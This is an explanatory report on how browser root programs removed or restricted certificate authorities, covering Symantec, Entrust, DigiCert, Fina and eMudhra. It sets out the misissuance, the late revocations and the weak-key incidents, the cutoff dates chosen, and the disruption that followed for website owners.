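Symantec and Google were counting different things. Symantec's 127 were the certificates from Ayer's list that it had traced to CrossCert and confirmed as misissued. Google's 30,000 matches the total that the four partners had approved, which Mozilla put at more than 10,000 from CrossCert and more than 20,000 from the other three. Nobody had shown that most of these certificates contained false information, but the checks behind them were unreliable. In some of CrossCert's cases, the records were too incomplete to establish whether staff had made the necessary phone calls.

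Google's wording was misleading, since many readers took it to mean 30,000 certificates in the wrong hands. One commenter on the announcement complained of inflated numbers and a witch hunt. Google's wording is easier to defend if "misissuance" includes issuing through a partner without a proper audit, which breaks the rules even when the certificate is correct. Symantec's count of 127 was accurate but narrower. It covered incorrect certificates that Symantec had found because they contained conspicuous words like "test", and the same search would have missed an incorrect certificate with an ordinary name.

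The dispute mattered because the Baseline Requirements oblige a CA to revoke a certificate once it learns that the certificate was issued improperly. Symantec refused to revoke the partners' certificates all at once, arguing that this would disrupt thousands of organisations without a clear security benefit. It promised to recheck every CrossCert certificate and to review the records for the others. Mozilla acknowledged that Symantec had shut down the partner programme quickly, but pointed out that for three of the four firms the review would depend on the firms' own records, which were also in doubt.

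Google argued for removing Symantec because it had repeatedly lost control of who could issue certificates, had not disclosed problems it knew about, and had explained them only when questioned. None of Google's complaints rested on a known attack against users. Google was judging how Symantec was likely to behave in future, which required much less evidence than proving harm and left more room for disagreement about the penalty.

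### From a short leash to full removal

Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of the certificates that were valid in January 2015. Google also cited Firefox usage data in which Symantec's certificates accounted for 42 per cent of certificate checks. It warned that this figure overstated the likely damage, because it gave heavy weight to busy sites, many of which would renew their certificates in time anyway. Still, removing Symantec all at once would have caused browsers to show warnings on many sites, and Google feared that users would learn to ignore them.

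Google's March proposal would have let Symantec keep issuing certificates under tighter restrictions. Successive versions of Chrome would reduce the maximum lifetime of the Symantec certificates they accepted from 33 months to nine. Symantec's extended validation certificates would lose their special display in the address bar for at least a year.

Website owners objected. One developer said the schedule was so confusing that it would be hard to tell when a given certificate would fail, and added that the change was gradual only for Google, since any one site would break on a particular day. Another accused Google of hurting innocent customers to punish Symantec, and asked why it did not just make Symantec repeat its checks. Repeating the checks would have been the least disruptive option, but it relied on the company whose checking was in question, and Google had already complained that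 Symantec's proposed repairs used information known to be faulty.

After four months of talks with Symantec and Mozilla, Google published its final plan on 27 July. It gave website owners more time but was much harsher on Symantec, whose existing systems would lose all trust. From 1 December 2017, an independently run CA would have to check applicants and issue certificates on Symantec's behalf. Symantec would meanwhile have to build new systems if it wanted to return.

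The vendors disagreed mainly about how long to keep trusting the oldest certificates. Markham (2017), in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, wrote that he had suggested December 2017 on behalf of Mozilla, but Google chose April 2018. Google considered October too soon and rejected December because many companies freeze their computer systems over the holidays. It also skipped the next two releases because preparations for them would fall around the holidays and the new year.

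Several people on Mozilla's mailing list thought this far too generous. Alex Gaynor argued that a company that couldn't replace a certificate within four months had bigger problems, and that a CA should not gain from dragging out the process. J.C. Jones was also impatient but advised Mozilla to keep to Google's date, because most users would remain exposed through Chrome whatever Firefox did, and an earlier date would force Mozilla to spend months explaining why some sites worked in one browser and not the other. Mozilla's default was to accept Google's date, and Firefox followed within weeks of it. Google changed its plan in response to the public discussion, but it made the final decision itself and bypassed the usual approval step for changes to Chrome.

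### What each release stopped accepting

| Release | Date | Certificates it stopped accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 65 | Early 2018 | Those that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017 |
| Chrome 66 | April 2018 | Those issued before 1 June 2016 |
| Firefox 60 | May 2018 | Those issued before 1 June 2016 |
| Chrome 70 | From October 2018 | All the rest from the old systems |

Google's logging requirement took effect on 1 June 2016. Outsiders could inspect almost everything Symantec issued after that date, but much of what it had issued earlier was invisible to them. Chrome therefore dropped the older certificates first and could wait longer to drop the others. Logging, which had seemed a mild penalty when Google demanded it in 2015, let Chrome remove Symantec's certificates in order of risk.

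Chrome sorted the certificates by the start date written inside each one. The CA writes that date and could falsify it, which is one reason later removals used the SCT date instead.

Under the schedule, a site owner who replaced an old certificate in the autumn of 2017 with one from Symantec's existing systems had to replace it again before Chrome 70. Site owners could avoid the second replacement by switching to another CA or by waiting for the new systems to open in December.

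Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) exempted certificates issued by a small number of separately run and audited CAs that depended on Symantec's roots. Google and Apple ran such CAs, and Google used its own for many of its websites. The exemption was reasonable because Symantec did not control how these CAs issued certificates. It also benefited Google, because without it Chrome would have blocked some of Google's own pages.

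### What broke

In December 2017, the security company Rapid7, which regularly scans the internet, found more than seven million still-valid certificates from Symantec's three main brands (Rapid7, 2017). Nearly 525,000 certificates were due to fail at the first cutoff in the spring.

By March 2018, about 1 per cent of the million most popular websites still had certificates that Firefox 60 would reject, according to Mozilla. Many more had certificates that would fail in the autumn. In July, Mozilla found these on 3.5 per cent of the top million sites, or about 35,000, although the number had fallen by more than 20 per cent in two months. Those sites had about three months to replace them.

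Most of them did, but SecurityWeek reported in October that well over 1 per cent of the top million sites, more than 10,000, still had to switch. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* suggested that the owners either had not heard about the change or were waiting for the last possible moment. Mozilla postponed the final step, which it had planned for Firefox 63 that month.

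Google went ahead but spread the change over several weeks. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome 70 applied it first to a small percentage of users and then gradually to everyone. Sites that had not switched therefore got complaints from a few visitors before the change reached the rest. Those visitors saw a full-page warning, but pages that loaded images or scripts from an affected server could lose them without this warning.

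Apple had partly stopped trusting Symantec's certificates by September 2018 and planned to finish that autumn, according to Wordfence's *Reminder* (2018). Microsoft announced its plan later than the others. The total disruption is hard to estimate because the figures count websites, not failed visits, and a site among the million most popular may have only a modest audience. But most of the affected owners switched in time, and they could get replacement certificates for free.

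### What became of the business

Symantec never built the new systems. On 2 August 2017, six days after Google published its final plan, Symantec (2017) announced it was selling its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million in cash and roughly 30 per cent of DigiCert's shares. DigiCert took over Symantec's customers, issued certificates from its own systems and replaced the affected Symantec certificates free of charge.

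The sale does not look like a disaster for Symantec. Its accounts for the last quarter of 2017, when it expected to complete the deal, show a $658 million gain on a divestiture, almost certainly this sale. The business might have fetched more without the scandal, but Symantec did better than DigiNotar's owner, which was left with a bankrupt subsidiary. Symantec's customer list was still valuable because a trusted CA could serve them the next day.

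### Was Symantec too big to remove?

Browser vendors removed Symantec even though it was larger than Comodo, whose survival in 2011 had suggested that a CA could become too large to punish. Symantec's size did delay its removal. DigiNotar lost its place within days of the public discovery of a forged DigiNotar certificate, whereas 21 months passed between Ayer's post and the release of Chrome 70. Throughout those months, browsers accepted certificates that the vendors considered unsafe.

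The comparison with DigiNotar exaggerates the effect of size, because the cases also differed in urgency. An attacker was using DigiNotar's forged certificate to read people's mail, while no similar attack was known in Symantec's case. If an intruder had been issuing false certificates through Symantec, browser vendors would have had to choose between leaving users exposed and breaking a large part of the web. Symantec's staged removal does not show which they would have chosen.

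Symantec's removal worked as well as it did because certificates are easy to replace. A website can buy an equivalent one from a competitor without its visitors noticing. DigiCert was also willing to take on millions of customers at once. If no other CAs had been able to take them, a longer timetable would only have delayed the damage.

Cooperation between the browser vendors also mattered. Google had observed that people tend to blame the browser when only one rejects a CA, and Mozilla spared Google that blame by adopting nearly the same dates.

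The outcome was weaker as a deterrent. Symantec lost its role as a CA, but it left with a large payment, and its customers had to replace their certificates. A big CA that expects to find a buyer has less to fear from removal than a small one that would go bankrupt.

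## Entrust, 2024: public incident reports and removal for repeated failures

In March 2024, a member of Google's root program told Entrust, an American CA, that some of its certificates lacked a web link that the rules required. The missing link put nobody at risk, and Entrust could have restored it within hours. Instead, it kept issuing faulty certificates for two weeks and took three months to revoke all 26,668 of them. That summer, Google and Mozilla announced they would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, and by early 2025 Entrust had sold its public certificate business.

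Google and Mozilla based their decisions about Entrust on its incident reports and on how it answered questions about them. Entrust had not suffered a break-in, as DigiNotar had, or lost track of who could issue its certificates, as Symantec had.

### How a CA reports an incident

Anyone with a Bugzilla account can ask questions about a CA's incident report, and the CA has to answer them. An incident is not a disgrace in itself. *Entrust mis-issues a certificate, Refuses To Follow CA/B Rules*, a newsletter article about the case, points out that any CA with a reasonable volume of business will have incidents.

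The report has a fixed format. The CA must include a timeline, trace the failure to a weakness in its systems or management, and give a due date for each repair. It must also attach the details of every affected certificate so outsiders can compare its list with the public logs.

When somebody reports a faulty certificate, the CA has 24 hours to investigate and send preliminary findings to that person and the certificate's owner. It must revoke the certificate within 24 hours in the most serious cases, such as a stolen key, and within five days for most other faults. The CA must also publish a first report within 72 hours of learning of the incident, and by 2026 the full report was due within 14 days.

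Missing any of these deadlines, not only the revocation deadline, counts as a new incident. Wilson (2026), who manages Mozilla's root program, lists three recent reporting incidents from the Hungarian CA Netlock. Netlock published one full report late, missed the 72-hour limit on another occasion, and left the section on related incidents out of a third report.

Mozilla allows a CA to revoke certificates late only if the CA decides that prompt revocation would do more harm than the delay. The CA must justify this for each customer, and it can't simply assert that the certificates are safe. The CA makes the decision itself, and Mozilla judges it afterwards.

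Root programs do not fine CAs for bad reports. A CA may argue that a rule is wrong, but it must obey the rule while it does so, and both its arguments and its mistakes stay on the public record. California also requires frontier developers to report some incidents, but to a state office rather than on a public page.

### The missing link

Every CA publishes a practice statement, which describes how it checks applicants and issues certificates. The rules for extended validation certificates required each certificate to link to this document. In September 2023, a change to the Baseline Requirements discouraged such links in website certificates because they make certificates bigger and the information is available elsewhere. Entrust then dropped the link from its extended validation certificates without noticing that the separate rules for those certificates still required it.

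Ryan Dickson of Google's root program reported more than ten faulty certificates to Entrust on 4 March 2024, in a personal capacity, while on parental leave. Two days later Paul van Brouwershaven of Entrust opened the public report, *Entrust: EV TLS Certificate cPSuri missing* (2024), which attributed the fault to the mismatch between the two sets of rules. It did not include the number of faulty certificates or whether Entrust had stopped issuing them. One commenter asked about both, and another linked to a new certificate with the same fault.

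Van Brouwershaven replied that Entrust would not stop issuing the certificates or revoke any of them. He argued that the missing link harmed nobody, while replacing the certificates would burden thousands of customers, including banks and governments. Most of these customers installed certificates by hand. Entrust was drafting a proposal to change the rule, and he thought it wrong to make CAs spend time on "matters driven solely by principle". One commenter noted that he was also vice-chair of the CA/Browser Forum, which had made the rule.

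He was probably right about the harm, since nobody in the discussion described how an attacker could exploit the missing link. But Entrust's argument applied only to revoking existing certificates. It could have put the link back in new ones without troubling any existing customer. Its case against revocation also raised a worse problem, because if its customers needed months to replace their certificates, they would need months in an emergency too. One commenter asked whether Entrust could replace 24,000 certificates within a day if somebody stole their keys. Another pointed out that a different CA had revoked 2.7 million certificates in five days.

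Wilson asked Entrust to stop issuing faulty certificates and to open a second report on its failure to revoke them. Entrust did neither until 18 March, when Dickson, back from leave, wrote on behalf of Chrome that Entrust's response "fails to meet our expectations" and asked 11 questions. Entrust corrected its certificates within ten hours and agreed to revoke the old ones.

It then had trouble counting them.

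| Number | Where it came from | Why it differed |
|---:|---|---|
| 24,819 | Entrust's first investigation | Entrust was still issuing faulty certificates |
| 24,246 | Entrust's first list | Omitted certificates that had expired or that it had already revoked |
| At least 25,086 | A commenter's search of public records | Did not cover every CA that Entrust ran |
| 26,641 | Entrust's second list | Omitted some certificates from two of Entrust's other CAs |
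| 26,653 | Entrust's third list | Omitted 15 certificates that Entrust had wrongly called unaffected |
| 26,668 | Entrust's later updates | Equals the third list plus those 15 |

The commenters found the gaps by comparing Entrust's lists with public records of certificates. The 15 omitted certificates had a second fault, which turned out to affect 1,176 certificates and became another incident. By May, Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) listed more than a dozen reports from that spring, several of them about how Entrust had handled the others. For example, Entrust took nearly 26 hours to confirm the original fault and about 43 hours to send its preliminary findings, which were due within 24 hours.

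One dispute concerned 6,008 certificates whose only fault was a mismatch with Entrust's own practice statement. While rewriting the statement in a hurry, Entrust had put a line in the wrong place, so the certificates it issued over four days in March did not match the document. Entrust (2024) accepted that this counted as misissuance, but decided to correct the document and not to revoke the certificates. Revoking them would have meant replacing each one with an almost identical certificate. Entrust's choice was easier to defend here than in the first case, but by then it had refused to revoke so often that few commenters gave it the benefit of the doubt.

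### Ninety-four days instead of five

Entrust reported its progress each week in *Entrust: Delayed revocation of EV TLS certificates with missing cPSuri* (2024). The certificates belonged to 944 customer accounts, and hundreds of Entrust employees worked on the problem. By 1 May, Entrust had dealt with 55 per cent of the certificates. It revoked the last ones in the first week of June, 94 days after Dickson's report.

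Entrust's reasons for missing the five-day deadline did it more damage than the delay itself. Several other CAs also missed the deadline that spring, some by more than a month. In May, Entrust published a spreadsheet of the 8,580 certificates it had not yet revoked, giving the same two reasons for each: revocation might cause significant harm, and the certificate served critical infrastructure. A commenter traced the certificates to 33 organisations, with JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and Bank of America holding the most.

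Another commenter looked up some of the names. The first belonged to a development server at a Canadian bank, and others in the first twenty belonged to test systems at Delta. Entrust conceded that test and development systems were not critical infrastructure and that it had not checked its customers' claims. It said it had begun to question requests for delay and had approved none in a later round of revocations.

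Entrust also posted a copy of its March email to customers with the instructions blacked out. A commenter who had seen the original said Entrust had told customers to choose "Revoke within 30 days", although the same email set a five-day deadline. Entrust denied hiding anything and said its software had offered only two options, immediately or within 30 days. Mike Shaver, who used to oversee Mozilla's root program, found the email fairly harmless but was much more troubled by the redaction, because Entrust had hidden the passage that undercut its claim to have pressed customers to hurry.

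These exchanges mattered because Mozilla had not been planning to remove Entrust. When a commenter asked in early April to discuss distrusting Entrust, Wilson replied that the company had been responsive and that Mozilla was not considering removal. A second commenter asked how he could reconcile that with two weeks of deliberate misissuance.

### The promises of 2020

In May, Mozilla demanded a full explanation from Entrust by 7 June. Its letter opened the public discussion that Mozilla (2024) used to assess the replies. In the letter, Mozilla described the original faults as relatively minor and complained mainly about how Entrust had responded to them. Entrust had also had similar problems before.

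In 2020 Entrust had issued certificates that used a different hash function from the one Mozilla required. Morton (2020), reporting for the company in *Entrust: Late Revocation due to SHA-256 hash algorithm*, wrote that it first planned to let them expire, then agreed to revoke them but missed the five-day limit. Entrust then made seven promises. It would never again decide not to revoke, and it would plan to revoke within 24 hours or five days, as the rules required. It would warn customers of these deadlines and encourage them to automate. It would also test its certificates against new rules, learn from other CAs' incidents and keep its error-checking software up to date.

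By June 2024 Entrust had openly broken the first two promises and could show little progress on several others. It had never written down a policy for deciding when to allow a delay. Entrust explained in its report that only a few employees in the certificate business had known about the promises. One commenter found this hard to accept, because the employee who had posted the promise never to refuse revocation also announced in 2024 that Entrust had decided not to revoke.

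Entrust's first report left so many questions unanswered that the company sent a longer one two weeks later. In it, Entrust now admitted to organisational failures and promised new managers, committees and procedures. Shaver doubted that new managers would help. He argued that employees had put customers' convenience first because they believed the company wanted them to.

Outsiders also had no way to verify most of the new promises. A former engineer at Let's Encrypt and Google's CA suggested some that outsiders could check, but Entrust did not offer them. The engineer proposed that Entrust limit its certificates to 180 days, then to 90, and stop issuing them manually. Anyone could have confirmed the shorter lifetimes from the logs. Having to replace certificates more often would also have given customers a reason to automate, which would have made the next mass revocation easier.

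Several commenters in the discussion also noticed that Entrust changed course when Google commented, even if Mozilla had already made the same point. In June, Entrust stopped defending another batch of disputed certificates only after Google's representative called them misissued. This is not surprising, since Chrome has several times as many users as Firefox, but it suggests that public criticism had little effect on Entrust without the threat of removal from Chrome.

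### Removal by date

Google announced its decision on 27 June 2024, six days after Entrust's second report. The Chrome Security Team said that six years of compliance failures, broken commitments and a lack of measurable progress had eroded its confidence in Entrust's "competence, reliability, and integrity". It did not allege that anyone had attacked users with an Entrust certificate. Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, likewise assured customers that the events had "no security implications", in a statement quoted in Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*.

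Chrome would reject Entrust certificates only if their log timestamp was after 11 November. Google had moved this cutoff from the end of October to match a Chrome release. The approach disrupted website owners much less than the removal of Symantec, which had forced many of them to replace working certificates. Owners could buy another Entrust certificate just before the cutoff and put off switching providers until it expired. Companies that used Entrust certificates on internal networks could override the block.

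Mozilla followed on 31 July. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, wrote that Entrust's new commitments were "not meaningfully different" from the ones it made in 2020 and broke. Firefox would accept only Entrust certificates issued by 30 November. Shaver agreed with the decision but asked why Mozilla had not used Google's date, since a site owner who tested a new certificate in one browser might wrongly assume it worked in both. According to DigiCert, Apple set a cutoff of 15 November for both email and website certificates.

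Andrew Ayer, whose search of the logs had exposed the CrossCert certificates in 2017, pointed out a flaw in the gentler method in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* (Ayer, 2024). Many programs other than Firefox use Mozilla's list, and those that can't apply a cutoff date have to either keep trusting Entrust completely or reject all its certificates, including the old ones that browsers still accept.

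After losing its place in the root stores, Entrust at first stayed in the market by arranging for another CA, SSL.com, to issue certificates to its customers while Entrust vetted the applicants. Mozilla approved the arrangement because SSL.com would control issuance and revocation and would answer for any incidents. By early 2025, Entrust had sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, the CA formerly called Comodo. That February, Wilson closed the report on the late revocations because Entrust was leaving the business, though some questions were still unanswered.

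The missing link alone seems a weak reason to remove Entrust. No one showed that its certificates named the wrong organisations, and Google let them run until they expired, which suggests that it did not consider them dangerous. The best case for removal concerns other CAs. Shaver argued that if Entrust could put off revocation to please big customers, CAs that enforced the deadline would lose business to it. Each exception also spared Entrust's customers a disruption they had agreed in their contracts to accept. A milder penalty might have worked in 2020, when Entrust had not yet broken its promises, but by 2024 a third set of promises would have been hard to believe.

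### DigiCert's revocation, July 2024

A month after Google's announcement, DigiCert, which had bought Symantec's certificate business, was in a similar position. Outsiders had discovered a mistake it had made over a long period, and it needed to revoke tens of thousands of certificates. DigiCert planned to revoke them all within 24 hours, but one customer went to court for a temporary restraining order to stop it, and DigiCert allowed five more days.

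In *CA Misissuance*, a post on his blog Unmitigated Risk, Hurst criticised DigiCert for taking too long to work out which certificates were affected and for having no clear plan to limit the disruption. But DigiCert accepted from the start that it had to revoke the certificates, and it needed days to do so, while Entrust had needed months. DigiCert stayed in the root stores. The difference in outcome fits the view that browsers punish resistance more than error, though DigiCert was also a much bigger CA and would have been harder to remove.

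The lawsuit also showed that a court can order a CA not to revoke certificates as quickly as it has promised browsers. If courts regularly granted such orders, customers rich enough to sue could keep faulty certificates working past the deadline.

### Who finds the mistakes

In March 2026 Hurst published statistics on 1,690 incidents that CAs and others had reported on Bugzilla between 2014 and 2025. According to Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, root programs found 52 per cent of them and outside tools, such as programs that search the public logs, found 14 per cent. CAs themselves found only 9 per cent, although they have full access to their own systems.

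These shares add up to 75 per cent, and Hurst does not explain who found the remaining incidents. Auditors and independent researchers probably found many of them, since many Bugzilla entries concern audit findings. Even if CAs had found all of the remaining quarter, their share would be about a third. The figures do not count a CA's success in catching bad certificates before signing them, because there is then no incident to report.

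Hurst has a commercial interest in finding that CAs are bad at monitoring themselves. His company's first product, ForgeIQX, tracks their policy documents and incident reports over time, as he describes in *When Compliance Records Become the Only Honest Signal*. He had also criticised Entrust in the Mozilla discussion. Others can check his counts against the public incident reports, but the counts depend on judgements about who "found" each incident and what kind of failure it was. Hurst acknowledges that classifying the removals took judgement.

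His figures on removal support judging CAs by their conduct over time. He attributes 14 of 16 removals to compliance failures. In ten of the 16, the CA already had a documented pattern of incidents, and the median time from first incident to removal was 3.2 years. "Compliance" is a broad label, though. An earlier list on his blog, *Exploring Browser Distrust*, includes the hacking of DigiNotar and three cases from 2013 to 2015 in which CAs had given out the power to issue certificates for other people's websites. If the later count covers the same events, at least two of these four must fall under compliance, so the label does not mean that users were safe.

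Hurst concludes that removal is largely predictable, but he describes only the CAs that browsers removed. A prediction would also need the number of CAs with equally bad records that stayed. An academic study by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, shows that there were some. They examined 379 incidents in detail, recording the CA, the year, the cause and whether the CA had disclosed the problem itself. They identified "serial and chronic offenders", some of which browsers had removed while others were still in the root stores. The study predates Entrust's removal and comes from researchers with no such product to sell. It supports Hurst's view that the same CAs fail repeatedly, but it also suggests that a bad record often does not lead to removal.

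### Can the root programs keep up?

In 2017 Mozilla's staff took part in 79 per cent of the incident discussions on Bugzilla. By 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk, they took part in 8 per cent and Google's staff in 18 per cent, while Microsoft's staff have never made a recorded comment on any. Mozilla and Google together now join at most about a quarter of the discussions. This is hard to reconcile with the Observatory's finding that root programs discovered more than half of all incidents, unless they discovered most of those in earlier years or the Observatory defines discovery broadly.

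The fall partly reflects a change in what CAs report. Governance failures, such as breaking one's own policy or missing a disclosure deadline, rose from 21 per cent of incidents in 2019 to 60 per cent in 2025. Some of these are minor. In September 2025 SwissSign opened 14 entries for its auditors' recommendations, such as testing backups, and in February 2026 at least eight CAs had entries for contact details missing from a shared database. Browser staff can safely ignore most of these minor entries.

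Wilson used AI to help analyse 141 reports that were open or resolved in January and February 2026. Most of the problems came from software that published wrong information or did not fully enforce the rules, and he found no sign of widespread recklessness. Entrust's problems also began with a rule that it had not built into its software correctly, but it stood out for how it behaved in the following weeks. A count of causes would not show that difference.

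CAs have also continued to revoke certificates late. Microsoft, which also runs a CA, opened a report in May 2025 about missing the five-day deadline. The report was still open in March 2026, with 190 comments.

Volunteers can do much of the reading that root programs have no time for. In Entrust's case, they corrected the list of certificates, exposed weak excuses and called for removal while Mozilla was still defending the company. But Entrust ignored for more than a week their requests to stop issuing faulty certificates, and gave in on the day Google joined the discussion.

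## Fina, 2025, and eMudhra, 2026: how quickly and how evenly browsers act

In September 2025, somebody noticed that Fina, a small Croatian CA, had issued certificates for a network address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates had been in public logs for months. Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not trust Fina, but Windows did. In October 2026, a researcher reported that anyone could work out eight signing keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA that all four major root programs trusted. Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys within three hours, but some other software remained exposed for weeks.

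### Certificates for 1.1.1.1

Most certificates name a domain, but some name a numerical address. At 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare runs a service that translates website names into network addresses over an encrypted connection, so nobody along the way can read or alter the lookups. Fina issued certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. On 3 September 2025, somebody reported two of them on Mozilla's public mailing list.

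Unmitigated Risk (2025), Hurst's blog, reported that both certificates dated from May and were still valid, and found a pattern of similar certificates from Fina in the logs. Cloudflare later counted twelve, the earliest from February 2024, so Fina had been misissuing them in public for about a year and a half. Cloudflare runs a service that monitors the logs for website owners, but it had missed certificates for one of its own best-known addresses.

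To exploit one of these certificates, an attacker would also have had to divert the victim's traffic, for example by announcing a false route to other networks. The attacker could then have read the victim's lookups and sent back false answers. Unmitigated Risk also warns that the attacker could have taken over secure web sessions. That seems overstated. A false answer might send a bank's customer to the attacker's machine, but the browser would still require a certificate for the bank's name. Hurst thinks the repeated misissuance looks more like an accident than an attack.

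Microsoft told reporters that it had asked Fina to act immediately and was blocking the certificates. That protected Windows users from the known certificates, but it didn't explain why Fina was on Microsoft's list. Microsoft's policy asks CAs to offer "broad value to Windows customers and the internet community", and Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates. A small CA can matter a great deal in its own country, as DigiNotar did to the Dutch state, but Microsoft was letting Fina vouch for any website in the world.

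### Microsoft's longer list

Microsoft trusts 346 roots, more than any other vendor, according to Unmitigated Risk. Grindal and colleagues counted fewer than 250 in 2023, so the higher figure probably includes roots that Microsoft accepts only for other purposes, such as signing software. Microsoft's list contained 16 eMudhra roots, compared with two on Chrome's.

A longer list means fewer warnings for users and more organisations to supervise. Microsoft does little of that supervision in public, since it is absent from the Bugzilla discussions. Its staff may well question CAs privately, but then other vendors can't learn from the answers and outsiders can't correct them, as outsiders did with Entrust's answers. Hurst argues that if Microsoft wants a more permissive list, it should pay for the staff and automated log monitoring needed to oversee it.

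### Eight keys that anyone could guess

A private key should be a random number too large for anyone to guess. On 30 April 2025, eMudhra held a key ceremony, a formal session for creating a CA's signing keys. Keyfactor's *eMudhra CA Key Compromise* (2026) relays the company's preliminary explanation that a script was flawed and staff mistakenly used a weaker set of keys when requesting certificates for new intermediates.

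The weak keys contained almost no randomness, so they had very few possible values. Anyone could try each value, calculate the matching public key and compare it with the one in eMudhra's published certificate. MK reports in *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup* that this took less than a second. Six of the keys could sign website certificates, and the other two could sign software. An attacker with one of the six could have impersonated any website.

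There may have been an early warning in June 2025, when the CA Sectigo told eMudhra that the revocation lists for six eMudhra intermediates had invalid signatures. eMudhra's email filter quarantined Sectigo's first message. eMudhra later blamed an incorrect key configuration in its report (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2025). The public thread on the weak keys, Mozilla Bugzilla's *Private key compromise of eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (2026), links to that report, and the mix-up at the ceremony could explain both the weak keys and the invalid signatures. If the certificates contained the weak public keys while eMudhra's equipment signed with the intended keys, the signatures would not have matched. In that case, the mistake caused visible errors within weeks, but nobody traced them to their cause.

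The certificates were public for about 18 months before anyone discovered the weakness, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. On 17 October 2026 a researcher called Wayne sent the root programs a signature made with each of the eight keys. Anyone could check the signatures against eMudhra's certificates, as *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) explains, and only somebody with the private keys could have made them. eMudhra therefore had nothing to dispute, whereas Symantec had argued for months about how many certificates it had misissued.

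### What Chrome did

Google received the report at 18:05 UTC and blocked the keys less than two hours later. Chrome regularly downloads a list of blocked certificates and keys, separately from its own updates, so users didn't have to install anything or restart the browser.

Google blocked the keys themselves because each of the six website intermediates had two certificates. One led to eMudhra's own root, and the other, signed by Sectigo, led to a root called AAA Certificate Services. If Chrome had blocked only the first, an attacker could have used the second. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that the block covered every certificate with the same key.

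This first step broke no websites because eMudhra had never issued customer certificates from the eight intermediates. Google then removed the root above them, emSign ECC Root CA - G3. This did affect customers, because eMudhra had issued certificates under that root through other intermediates. The company initially estimated that about 30,000 certificates would need replacing, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026).

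Chrome still trusted one other eMudhra root, emSign Root CA - G1. Google, other root programs and members of the public asked eMudhra on Bugzilla how it had created and handled the rest of its keys. On 22 October, with these questions still open, the company announced that it would leave the global website certificate business and move its customers to other CAs. It apologised and said it had found no evidence of misuse, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). Misuse would be hard to rule out, though, because a forger could have targeted software that doesn't check whether a certificate is in the logs.

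In early November Google announced that it would cut off the G1 root too. It acted because eMudhra had not answered its questions well enough to show that the danger was limited to the eight known keys, although Google had no proof that any key under G1 was weak. The burden of proof was on the CA, as it had been with Entrust.

eMudhra's own report, filed on 10 November, suggests that Google was right to worry. anoni.net's *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026) describes what it revealed. eMudhra had created eight more intermediate keys at the same ceremony. These were not weak, but all 16 had passed through the memory of an ordinary computer, outside the secure hardware meant to protect them. eMudhra could not show that it had followed its own rules for moving keys, and it revoked the eight additional intermediates on 7 November. It gave the reason as "cessation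 of operation". A commenter asked why it hadn't called this a key compromise, and a week after the revocation eMudhra had not replied.

### Why the cutoff spared existing sites

As with Entrust, Google based the cutoff on the log date. Chrome rejects a certificate under the G1 root only if its earliest SCT is later than 23:59:59 UTC on 16 November 2026. Existing certificates already had earlier SCTs, and eMudhra could not backdate the SCTs for new certificates because the logs supply the date.

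Google's notice says that "Chrome 153 and higher" will enforce the limit, but also that the change should coincide with the release of Chrome 158 on 17 November. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) says that Chrome 153 came out on 8 September and that a new version would follow every two weeks, which puts Chrome 158 on 17 November. The "153" may be a mistake, or it could be deliberate if Google meant to send the new rule to older versions of Chrome as well, since it numbers its root store separately from the browser.

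### What the other vendors did

Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC, two hours after Google, and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59. Like Chrome, Firefox downloads a list of blocked certificates without a browser update, a feature Mozilla introduced in 2015. Apple and Microsoft blocked the certificates over the next three days.

| Software | Blocked the weak keys | Later steps against eMudhra's roots |
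|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 17 October | Removed G3; stopped accepting new certificates under G1 after 16 November |
| Firefox | 17 October | Removed G3 from Mozilla's shared list; set the same cutoff for G1 |
| Safari, Mail and other apps that use Apple's security system | 19 October | |
| Command-line tools supplied with macOS | 9 November | Removed five roots, including G3 and G1 |
| Windows and Edge | 20 October | Removed six roots in October and the other ten from 16 November |

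Two programs on the same Mac can rely on different lists. Safari used Apple's central security system, which blocked the certificates automatically. The command-line tools that programmers use to download code relied on a separate file, and users had to install an update to fix it. Apple released that update 23 days after Wayne's report.

Microsoft was slower than Google to block the keys, but its final decision was harsher. On 16 November it began removing all of eMudhra's remaining roots, with no exception for certificates issued earlier. Microsoft (2026) warned that certificates under those roots would lose default trust as the change reached each product. A site with an eMudhra certificate from October could open normally in Chrome and fail in Edge on the same computer. Google's cutoff was meant to give site owners time, but owners who also wanted visitors from Edge could not use that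 time.

Other software makers had to produce their own fixes. Firefox was already safe, but Mozilla also removed the G3 root from its shared list. Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* explains that many other programs use that list but can't block individual intermediates. The removal protected those programs' users but also cut them off from some legitimate sites. The developers of the Go programming language released new versions that blocked the certificates. A widely used list for Python programs dropped eMudhra's roots, and its maintainers later narrowed the removal.

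The Indian government formed a team to investigate, as EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra's Weak Certificate Keys* (2026) reported on 22 October. By then the four vendors had blocked the keys, and eMudhra was leaving the business.

### Customers who may have had to move twice

On 28 October, eMudhra said that American customers with about 30,800 certificates under the G3 root had moved to the G1 root. But on 10 November InCommon, which supplies certificates to universities and research institutions in the United States, told its members that its G1 issuer was "no longer viable for public trust". InCommon switched to another CA, SSL.com, and asked members to replace the affected certificates by the end of 16 November.

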